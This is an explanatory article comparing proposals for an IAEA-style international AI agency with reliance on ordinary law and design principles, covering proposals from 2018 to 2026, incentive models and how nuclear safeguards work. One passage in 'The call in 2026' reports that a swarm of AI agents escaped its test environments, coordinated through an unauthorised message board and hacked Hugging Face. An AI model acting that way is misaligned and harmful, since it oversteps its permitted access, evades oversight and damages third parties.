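# Regulating AI through new international agencies or through ordinary law and design principles

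## What the dispute is about

People who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where the rules should come from. Some call for a new international body, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons. A few look instead to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, trade marks and copyright. Others regard AI as a general-purpose technology, with many uses across the economy, like electricity or computing. They would leave a faulty diagnosis to medical law and a biased loan decision to discrimination law, and add some rules on how developers build their systems. The argument goes back at least to 2018, and it came before the UN Security Council in September 2026.

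### Models, treaties and ordinary law

An AI model is a computer program that developers train instead of writing by hand. It consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers process huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The trained model is stored as a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run many copies of it at once. Engineers call the computing work of training and running a model "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

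Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, take the most compute, and few companies can afford to make them, but their abilities still spread. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with the hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and gain part of the stronger model's ability without having its weights.

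An international organisation is a standing body that states create by treaty, with its own staff, budget and powers. It can gather information, write standards, hear disputes and, where a state has consented, carry out verification, which means checking whether a party keeps an agreement without relying on trust. The standard example is the IAEA's safeguards, an accounting and inspection system for checking that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state that never joined has no obligations to the organisation, and most treaties let members leave. No such organisation has police who could shut down a data centre against the host government's wishes. Inspectors who find a breach report it, and other states decide what to do. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members holds a veto, and most leading AI developers are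 in two of those five, the United States and China.

States often prefer to promise less than a treaty would demand. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (2020), the lawyer Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith explain the options with a test from the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Under this test, law is hard when its rules create a legal obligation, are precise or can become so through later rulings, and give a third party authority to interpret and enforce them. Law that is weaker on any of these counts is softer. In the debate over AI, soft law mostly means the softest kind: declarations, codes and principles that are not legally binding.

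Ordinary law is law that applies to AI but was not written for it. Under the law of negligence, a person who carelessly injures someone owes compensation, whatever tool was involved. Product liability holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods, consumer protection forbids misleading claims to customers, and discrimination law forbids lenders from rejecting people because of their race, whether a clerk or a program sorted the applications. National courts and regulators enforce these laws and can order a company to pay or to stop, which an international organisation usually cannot do. A design principle is a rule about how to build a system, for example that it should keep logs or that a person should be able to stop it. It is only advice until a statute, a court or a contract adopts it.

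### Four choices inside one question

The choice between founding an agency and relying on ordinary law involves four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is whether states should regulate AI alone or together. A national parliament can act without waiting for other countries, and its courts can enforce the laws it passes. But AI services cross borders, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that when the effects of regulation do too, separate national rules tend to conflict, which harms those subject to several of them. They add that domestic lawmakers have limited ability and will to control the effects of their rules abroad. Harmonisation is a middle course in which countries keep their own laws and enforcement but bring those laws into line with common minimum rules.

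States could act together without creating a new body, either by giving the work to an existing organisation or by dividing it among several. Dividing it produces what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Governments face the same choice at home, where they can set up an AI regulator or tell their existing medicines, aviation and banking regulators to deal with AI in their own fields.

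People also disagree about whether rules should apply to the technology, such as every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or to what people do with it. Rules on uses let legislators regulate medical diagnosis strictly and film recommendations lightly. They work less well when the danger lies in a general ability, since a model that can help a chemist might also help a poisoner, and nobody knows in advance which of them will use it.

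The last of the four issues is timing. Ex ante rules require licences, tests or audits before a product is released, while ex post rules apply after harm has occurred, mainly through damages and fines. Ex ante rules burden the makers of safe products as well as unsafe ones, and the regulator has to know what to test for. Ex post liability requires less foresight from the state, but it depends on a victim who can prove what caused the injury and a defendant who can pay. It also offers little protection against a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.

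Proposals seldom divide neatly into two groups, with international, new, technology-based and ex ante regulation on one side and the opposites on the other. OpenAI published the most famous proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, on 22 May 2023, six months after it released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote it with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even a machine with general human-level ability, and wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment and levels of security. Altman and his colleagues suggested that tracking compute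 and energy use might make the scheme workable.

So far this matches the first package. But the three authors wanted companies to begin voluntarily with elements of what the agency might later require, and individual countries to follow, before any agency existed. They wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to the survival or the whole future of humanity, and to leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country. Below the threshold they wanted no licences or audits. They thought the risks of 2023's systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies and that society's likely approaches would be adequate, which in practice largely means ordinary law. OpenAI thus asked for both models at once, for different systems, and much depends on where the line between them is drawn and who measures it. The company's own products at the time fell on the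 lightly regulated side.

### The proposals of 2018 to 2023

In 2018, before OpenAI suggested an agency, Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an intergovernmental body, possibly named the International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It was intended mainly for discussion and setting standards, not inspection. Officials, companies and academics would pool their expertise there early enough for policymakers to act ahead of the technology. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also noted a related proposal from Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach for "governance coordination committees", which would be national or international depending on the issue.

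In the 2020 version of their paper, the two were less insistent that a new body was needed. They called it "not necessarily the best and surely not the only option", because other bodies had since begun working on AI policy. These included the Global Partnership on AI (a French and Canadian initiative) and the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They still wanted one organisation to lead on AI policy, but were content for it to be an existing one with a new purpose.

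The 2023 debate was about something more intrusive. That June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported an agency along the lines of the IAEA. Ryan Nabil, a technology policy analyst in Washington, pointed out in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that other leaders who seemed to agree with Guterres had different institutions in mind. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, favoured something like CERN, the European laboratory where governments share the cost of particle physics research, which is very different from an inspectorate like the IAEA. Nabil himself opposed a broad global agency and preferred separate AI initiatives inside the UN bodies that already deal with arms control, human rights or development.

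Eighteen days after OpenAI's post, Ian Stewart objected to the nuclear comparison in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). He argued from the history of non-proliferation that states act collectively only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. They had agreed on this for nuclear weapons, but Stewart thought nobody had yet established how AI would lead to a catastrophe.

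Later the same month, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis published *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. They argued that software lacks the physical bottlenecks on which nuclear inspectors rely, and that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms already on record. Afina and Lewis, two of the best-known early critics of the nuclear model, still favoured control before release and an international body. They suggested controls on the release of AI products modelled on those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. They also wanted an international agency, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to supply governments with evidence. This agency could be new, or it could grow out of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency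 for telecommunications standards.

### The call in 2026

Stewart and his fellow critics were writing when evidence of AI systems escaping control was thin, but it has since grown. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the episode, which the UN's scientific panel on AI had described just as that autumn's General Assembly opened. The episode does not show that AI endangers humanity as a whole, but it gives governments an event to agree about. They have noticed, and AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier.

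On 16 September, a week before those speeches, Ivonne A-Baki told AFP that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas. A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and former trade minister of Ecuador, had been nominated by Tonga and was one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general. She spoke mainly about the need for the United States and China to reach an understanding, and said little about institutions. Her comparison is looser than the one OpenAI made in 2023, because IAEA safeguards cover civil material in states without nuclear weapons and do not limit the arsenals of states that have them. Also on 16 September, Guterres said that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported.

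On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where heads of AI companies spoke. Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, quotes him as saying that such decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for verifying commitments, common tests for models and a way for states to notify each other of serious incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, asked for compulsory disclosure of what agents had done, and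 for more open-source AI so that a few companies and countries would not hold all the power. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, a proposal that combines a design principle with a treaty.

According to Xinhua, none of the three executives asked the Council for an inspectorate. Altman went further in private. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October he described to OpenAI's staff three ways the development of superintelligence might end up under control: a body like the IAEA, a merger of the leading laboratories, or a single company growing strong enough to shut down its competitors. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating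 all rivals* (2026) reports that he favoured the first and called the last "terrible", while telling employees that OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), adds that he hoped to settle on a direction within a year. These accounts rest on what two people familiar with the meeting told reporters, and the remarks are not company policy. On 30 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman were instead asking for an agreement among the laboratories themselves on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

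Amodei has put more of his effort into national law. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared the coming effect of AI on policy with the effect of nuclear weapons on geopolitics, and wrote that transparency laws and export controls on chips were not enough. That month Anthropic proposed giving governments the authority to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. This would be ex ante control of the technology without an international organisation. Around the start of December, Amodei repeated his appeal for federal regulation of all frontier AI companies, to a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

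In his last weeks in office, Guterres has continued to call for an international approach. He asked in November for a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), and told the Security Council on the 24th that independent oversight should back the framework. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he drew comparisons there with aviation and medicine as well as nuclear energy.

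The American government opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February that the United States would "totally reject" it, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he warned the Security Council against letting dialogue drift in that direction. According to the Center on International Cooperation, China's ambassador took the opposite position. An agency created without US consent would have no right to enter the American premises of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

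## The case for an international body, and the range of models proposed

American opposition makes a new global agency unlikely for now, but it does not refute the argument for one. Supporters reason that some of the harm from AI crosses borders, so a state that regulates alone bears the burden of its rules while other states share the benefit. In their view, each government then has a reason to wait for others to act, or to attract business with weaker rules, and standards fall until a common body holds everyone to the same minimum. The best-known academic versions of this argument are *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and the political scientist Allison Carnegie worked on both papers, so the two are not independent. The author lists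 include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The argument and its weak points

Trager and colleagues describe several ways harm from AI can cross borders. People anywhere can use a model over the internet, thieves can copy its weights, and criminals can release a pathogen far from where AI helped design it. Ho and colleagues add that this weakens even domestic regulation, because a government that controls its own developers still has no control over the foreign models its residents use or the foreign accidents that affect them.

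Many other harms stay within one country. When a hospital's software misreads a scan, the patient, the hospital and the court that hears the claim are usually in the same country, even if the developer is not. Some of the statistics used to argue for global rules are also weaker evidence than they first appear. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report written largely by Chinese institutions, cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 cyberattacks, with or without AI, in the year to June 2024. Only 322 of them, about 3 per cent, hit more than one member state. That figure leaves out attacks launched from abroad against a single country, so the true cross-border share is higher. Trager and colleagues largely accept that many harms are local. They would let countries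 differ over privacy, for example, and want common minimum rules mainly for threats to public safety, which they associate with frontier models.

A simple game shows why cross-border harm might discourage regulation. Suppose countries A and B each have an AI industry and must choose between strict and lax safety rules. If both choose lax rules, each scores 0. A country that adopts strict rules loses 4 points, but its rules reduce the expected harm to both countries, which adds 3 points to each country's score. If only one country is strict, it also loses business worth 1 point to the other. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell lists A's score first.

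| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A lax** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If A and B are both strict, each gains 3 from its own rules and 3 from the other's, but loses 4 by being strict, for a score of 2. If only A is strict, it gains 3, loses 4, and loses another 1 in business that moves to B, while B gains 3 from A's rules and 1 from the extra business. Each scores 2 more by being lax, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose lax rules and score 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

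A promise to be strict does not help, because either country would gain by secretly breaking it. Monitoring leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged, so it helps only by letting each country make its own conduct depend on the other's. Suppose the game repeats every year, and each country stays strict until it learns that the other has cheated, after which it is lax for good. A country whose cheating is discovered after one year scores 4 once and 0 from then on, while an honest country scores 2 every year. Honesty is the better choice if the government values next year's result more than half as much as this year's. If the cheating stays hidden for three years, the cheat scores 4 three times, and the threshold rises from 50 to about 79 per cent. Slow inspection therefore requires more patient governments, and it may not work at all if leaders believe that a three-year lead in AI would settle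 the contest for good, because retaliation would come too late.

It is also hard to get states to accept inspections. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of the most demanding agreements for fear that others will cheat secretly, or that inspections will reveal state secrets to adversaries. Negotiations over verification were difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.

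The dilemma also depends on who gets the benefit. Suppose A's strict rules are still worth 6 in all, but the whole 6 goes to A's own people, and the same is true of B. If B is lax, A scores 1 by being strict and 0 by being lax. If B is strict, A scores 2 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A does better with strict rules in both cases, so no agency is necessary. This is the situation with harms that stay within a country's borders. A very large country may be close to it even with harms that spread, since so many of the people it protects are its own.

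A jurisdiction with a large market can also lead other countries to follow its rules. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation, which affected company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries. But the lawyer Jianyun Huang writes in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the EU's AI Act has not had the influence abroad that its supporters hoped for.

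The evidence that competition is already lowering standards is thin. Trager and colleagues write mostly about what could happen if states came to see lax rules as an advantage. Ho and colleagues report that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, which shows that the pressure exists but not that it has lowered standards. Huang says that developers gravitate towards the weakest jurisdiction, but names none that has moved. Other pressures favour higher standards. Companies under strict rules want their foreign rivals to face the same costs, and Trager and colleagues mention the view that this helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The common testing standards that Altman requested at the Security Council would also bind OpenAI's rivals. Companies also have reason to fear a competitor's disaster,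 as the nuclear industry learned after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

These arguments show at most that states should cooperate, which they can do without an agency. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), the fullest survey of the options, lists three approaches that need no new institution: national rules with effects abroad, such as export controls on chips; existing international law, including human rights law, applied to AI as it stands; and new duties for existing organisations. States can also sign treaties that set up no organisation, and keep them because each expects the others to do the same. Some scholars have proposed such an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Maas and Villalobos focus on new institutions, but warn that people who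 propose them often underestimate how far governments have turned to existing bodies and non-binding agreements.

Huang replies that an organisation makes bargaining easier, supplies information that all sides accept and makes it harder for members to back out. How much an organisation helps depends on what needs checking. Two countries that can watch each other by satellite do not need a third party to do it. Ho and colleagues doubt that states could check an AI treaty this way, and expect that they would have to negotiate access. If so, it is more practical for many countries to share one inspectorate than for each to send inspectors to all the others.

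### From names to functions

Most public proposals name an existing institution and suggest a version of it for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) presents case studies of several such institutions, commissioned from outside experts, and concludes that it is more useful to ask which tasks AI requires than which institution it most resembles. Ho and colleagues had taken this approach a year earlier, listing the tasks that might need doing internationally and grouping them into four possible institutions, any of which could be new or an existing body with extra duties.

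A proposed Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. It would have little research to draw on about systems that do not exist yet, and governments would try to influence its findings. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. States could report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, or the organization could audit national regulators or inspect large data centres. More intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on. Standards also take a long time to write, and a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

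The other two institutions would provide resources rather than regulate. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market neglects, much as Gavi does with vaccines. Governments could offer access to it as a reward for accepting safety rules. But general-purpose models also have dangerous uses, so the Collaborative might spread the abilities that the Governance Organization was trying to contain. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers shared computing power and access to companies' models so that they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Companies might refuse access for fear of leaks, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. Ho and colleagues do not claim that their way of dividing the work is the best, and they leave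 open whether any of the four institutions would succeed.

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for AI institutions and sorted them into seven types by function.

| Type | Main task | Usual precedents | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establish what is known, without prescribing policy | Climate panel (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus and norms | Bring governments to a common position, often through soft law | OECD, G7, G20 | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International Artificial Intelligence Organization |
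| Coordination of regulation | Align national rules and help states apply them | Civil aviation body (ICAO), money-laundering body (FATF) | Certification of countries |
| Enforcement | Prevent dangerous development or spread through licences, inspections or bans | IAEA | OpenAI's agency for superintelligence |
| Stabilisation and emergencies | Give early warning and coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
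| Joint research | Pool money, equipment and scientists | CERN, International Space Station | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits | Give poorer countries access | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The types overlap. The Governance Organization proposed by Ho and colleagues belongs to two of them because it would set standards and might also monitor compliance. An especially large number of proposals concern enforcement, and some go well beyond what the IAEA does. Alexey Turchin and colleagues suggested a control agency that they considered functionally equivalent to a world government for containing AI. Andrea Miotti proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with a moratorium barring everyone else from training models above a set amount of compute. Critics quoted in the review doubt that governments would agree even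 to IAEA-style oversight, whether or not it is technically possible.

By 2023, relatively few proposals dealt with emergency response. That gap has looked larger since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei's proposal that states send each other incident notices is one proposal of this kind. Maas and Villalobos thought others had overlooked a precedent, the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Under it, governments agree to share news of an accident, which is a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors.

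### Four precedents besides the IAEA

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research rather than doing its own. Unpaid scientists draft its reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, which makes it hard for those governments to dismiss the findings later. An AI version would copy this combination of expert drafting and official approval. Writing about the IPCC for Microsoft, Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona ask whether the most important knowledge about AI is in the open scientific literature, since much of it may belong to companies and defence ministries. The process is also slow. A major IPCC assessment takes up to four years, though a smaller body can be faster. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the July attack within about two months. Agreement on the facts also doesn't guarantee action. Annual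 greenhouse gas emissions rose from about 38 billion tonnes in 1988, when the UN founded the IPCC, to almost 55 billion in 2022.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for air travel. Technical panels draft a standard, the 36-member Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A state that departs from a standard has to notify ICAO. The agency's auditors examine national laws and regulators, not airlines, and publish their findings, but ICAO leaves penalties to its members. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did its own audit and found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards. Until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Supporters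 of an AI version want to copy this division of labour between an international auditor and national enforcers. Enforcement may be harder for AI, because a country can refuse to let an airliner land, but a model can arrive over the internet. ICAO has also done best on safety, where its members want much the same thing. On aircraft emissions, where their interests differ, China and Russia declined to join the voluntary phase of its scheme. In this respect, limits on frontier AI would probably resemble emissions more than safety.

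Twelve European governments founded CERN in the early 1950s to build particle accelerators. Members pay according to national income, and the founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to make its results public. LAION, an open-source AI group, wants a similar publicly overseen computing centre for AI, with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the physicist who wrote the chapter on CERN for Microsoft, expects an AI organisation could start much faster than CERN did, especially if an existing institution provided the administration, because buying computers takes less time than building an accelerator. However, CERN does not regulate anybody, and an AI laboratory modelled on it would leave private developers free to carry on as before. Publishing everything would also be dangerous if the results included the weights of a model that could help design weapons.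 CERN's founders did not have to deal with companies that were ahead of them and had commercial reasons to keep their work secret.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is a useful precedent for governments that want to move quickly because it has no founding treaty. It checks whether a country has suitable laws and, as Trager and colleagues note, whether the authorities apply them effectively. According to Ho and colleagues, many states that are not full members still adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interest. Banks also become wary of countries with bad ratings, which Julia Morse, in the subtitle of her book on FATF, calls "unofficial market enforcement". An AI body could publish similar ratings, but it is less clear who would react to them. Banks already have to check their customers and can pay heavily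 for mistakes. Cloud computing companies and chip makers might respond to AI ratings in the same way, but only if governments gave them similar duties. FATF also deals with conduct that nearly every government already treats as a crime, and there is no comparable agreement about what AI developers must not do.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed of these schemes, by Trager and colleagues, combines features of ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. States would first agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI and write them into national law. National regulators would license and supervise companies. A new International AI Organization would audit each country's regulatory system and decide whether to certify the country. Because companies would deal with their own government rather than foreign inspectors, there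 should be less fear of losing trade secrets than under an inspectorate like the IAEA. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Certified countries would enforce the rules through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. In the game above, a country gains 2 by being lax while the other is strict. If a country caught cheating also lost foreign markets worth 5, cheating would leave it worse off on average as long as inspectors caught more than two cheats in five.

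Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so each member would prefer that the others impose them. Trager and colleagues propose that, after a transition period, no country should get a certificate unless its own law contains the bans. A member that went on trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own access to the market. Governments would have to act together to stop enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them. To support tying rules to trade, Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims but those with a trade component are much more likely to succeed.

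The scheme depends on who joins first. The United States could pressure Mexico because the US is the world's largest market for air travel. No group of countries has similar leverage over the United States in AI, and a club without the United States and China could enforce its rules only by giving up most of the best models and the goods made with their help. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group might have to start and others join later. They hoped that a global summit would set a timetable, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced a voluntary declaration instead.

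It would also be hard to tell which goods to stop. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a pump whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with a similar problem by tracking certified timber from one owner to the next, but open-weight models would be harder to track because they can be downloaded for free. The scheme would not cover military and intelligence systems. The proposal started with civilian AI on the grounds that private companies led the field and arms control would take longer.

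A later variant avoids the problem of tracing AI through finished goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with certified regulation of frontier models be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Chips are physical objects, and at many steps in their production only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield states that his plan assumes the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Even then, control over any given level of ability would not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a model that costs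 a billion dollars to train today would cost about ten million in four years.

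## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works, and its record

The IAEA can plan its inspections around a fixed threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the amount needed for a bomb has stayed fairly stable since 1945, when about 6 kilograms destroyed Nagasaki. An "IAEA for AI" could not count on the same stability in compute, because the amount needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year. The IAEA's system also depends on a political bargain, which governments reached only after a more ambitious plan had failed.

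### From the Baruch Plan to the statute

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They did not believe that inspectors could monitor plants run by governments. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman sent to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

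*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies that draw on nuclear history, describes different explanations for this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Both explanations may be right, but the second is a problem for proposals to freeze the development of frontier models, since a freeze would keep whoever is ahead at the time in the lead.

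By December 1953 Britain also had the bomb. That month, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed something more modest, a new agency that would collect nuclear material from the powers that had it and make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. He presented this as a way to share civilian technology while preventing the spread of weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he was also trying to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side, and shape the new world order.

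The IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957. It offered countries technical help with nuclear energy, and a country that accepted the help also accepted inspections to check that it was not using it for weapons. The agency still does both jobs. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reported that at its general conference in September 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, talked about cancer treatment and training for developing countries as well as inspections. Many of the IAEA's roughly 180 member states have little or no nuclear industry to inspect, and the technical help gives them a reason to belong.

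### The treaty and the checks

The duty to forgo nuclear weapons comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, not from the IAEA's statute. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

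According to Nuclear Engineering International, the five recognised nuclear powers let the agency into selected facilities only. A table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, shows that in 2024 the IAEA based its conclusions about these five countries on ten facilities. The United States and China are therefore among the countries the IAEA checks least, and an AI treaty that checked the same countries as lightly would miss most of the leading developers.

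Safeguards in a state without nuclear weapons begin when the government declares its nuclear facilities, supplies their designs and reports how much material each one holds. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors compare the buildings with the designs, partly to learn where someone could take material out. They then count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. If a seal breaks or a camera stops, inspectors lose what they call continuity of knowledge and may have to measure everything again.

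The accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and has 107 at the end. It should have 110, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That may be theft or measurement error, since plutonium in powder or solution is hard to measure and some sticks to the pipes. If inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, and accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when nothing is missing, the standard error of the calculation must be at most about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.3 per cent of the plutonium passing through this plant. The usual international standard for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel is about 1 per cent, or 8 kilograms here, so accounting alone can't reliably detect such a loss at a large plant,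 and inspectors also need the seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

The IAEA calls these 8 kilograms a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. For uranium, the threshold depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, and enrichment raises that share.

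| Material | One significant quantity | Inspectors' target for detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three if it is in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The targets are shorter for material that can be turned into a weapon faster. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer needs much less than these amounts. But inspectors can use even a threshold that is too high to work out how accurate their instruments must be and how often they must visit. The threshold is also the same for every country, and governments that distrust each other can still agree on how much material was weighed.

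The 8-kilogram threshold is a physical estimate, but how a government must behave once it has that much material is a political matter. The NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment, and a state that enriches uranium far beyond what its reactors need can say that its purposes are peaceful. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses is, and that governments settled it through long negotiation. This is a reply to the objection that AI can't be compared to nuclear technology because nuclear technology has a hard line between those uses and AI does not.

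A country can also keep accurate accounts of the material it declares and hide the rest. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to address this. A state that adopts the voluntary protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and take environmental samples. According to JAEA's table, 137 states had a protocol in force alongside a full safeguards agreement in 2024, and the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. For most other states it could vouch only for the declared material. It drew no conclusion about 15 states with old agreements that exempt countries with little nuclear material from most checks.

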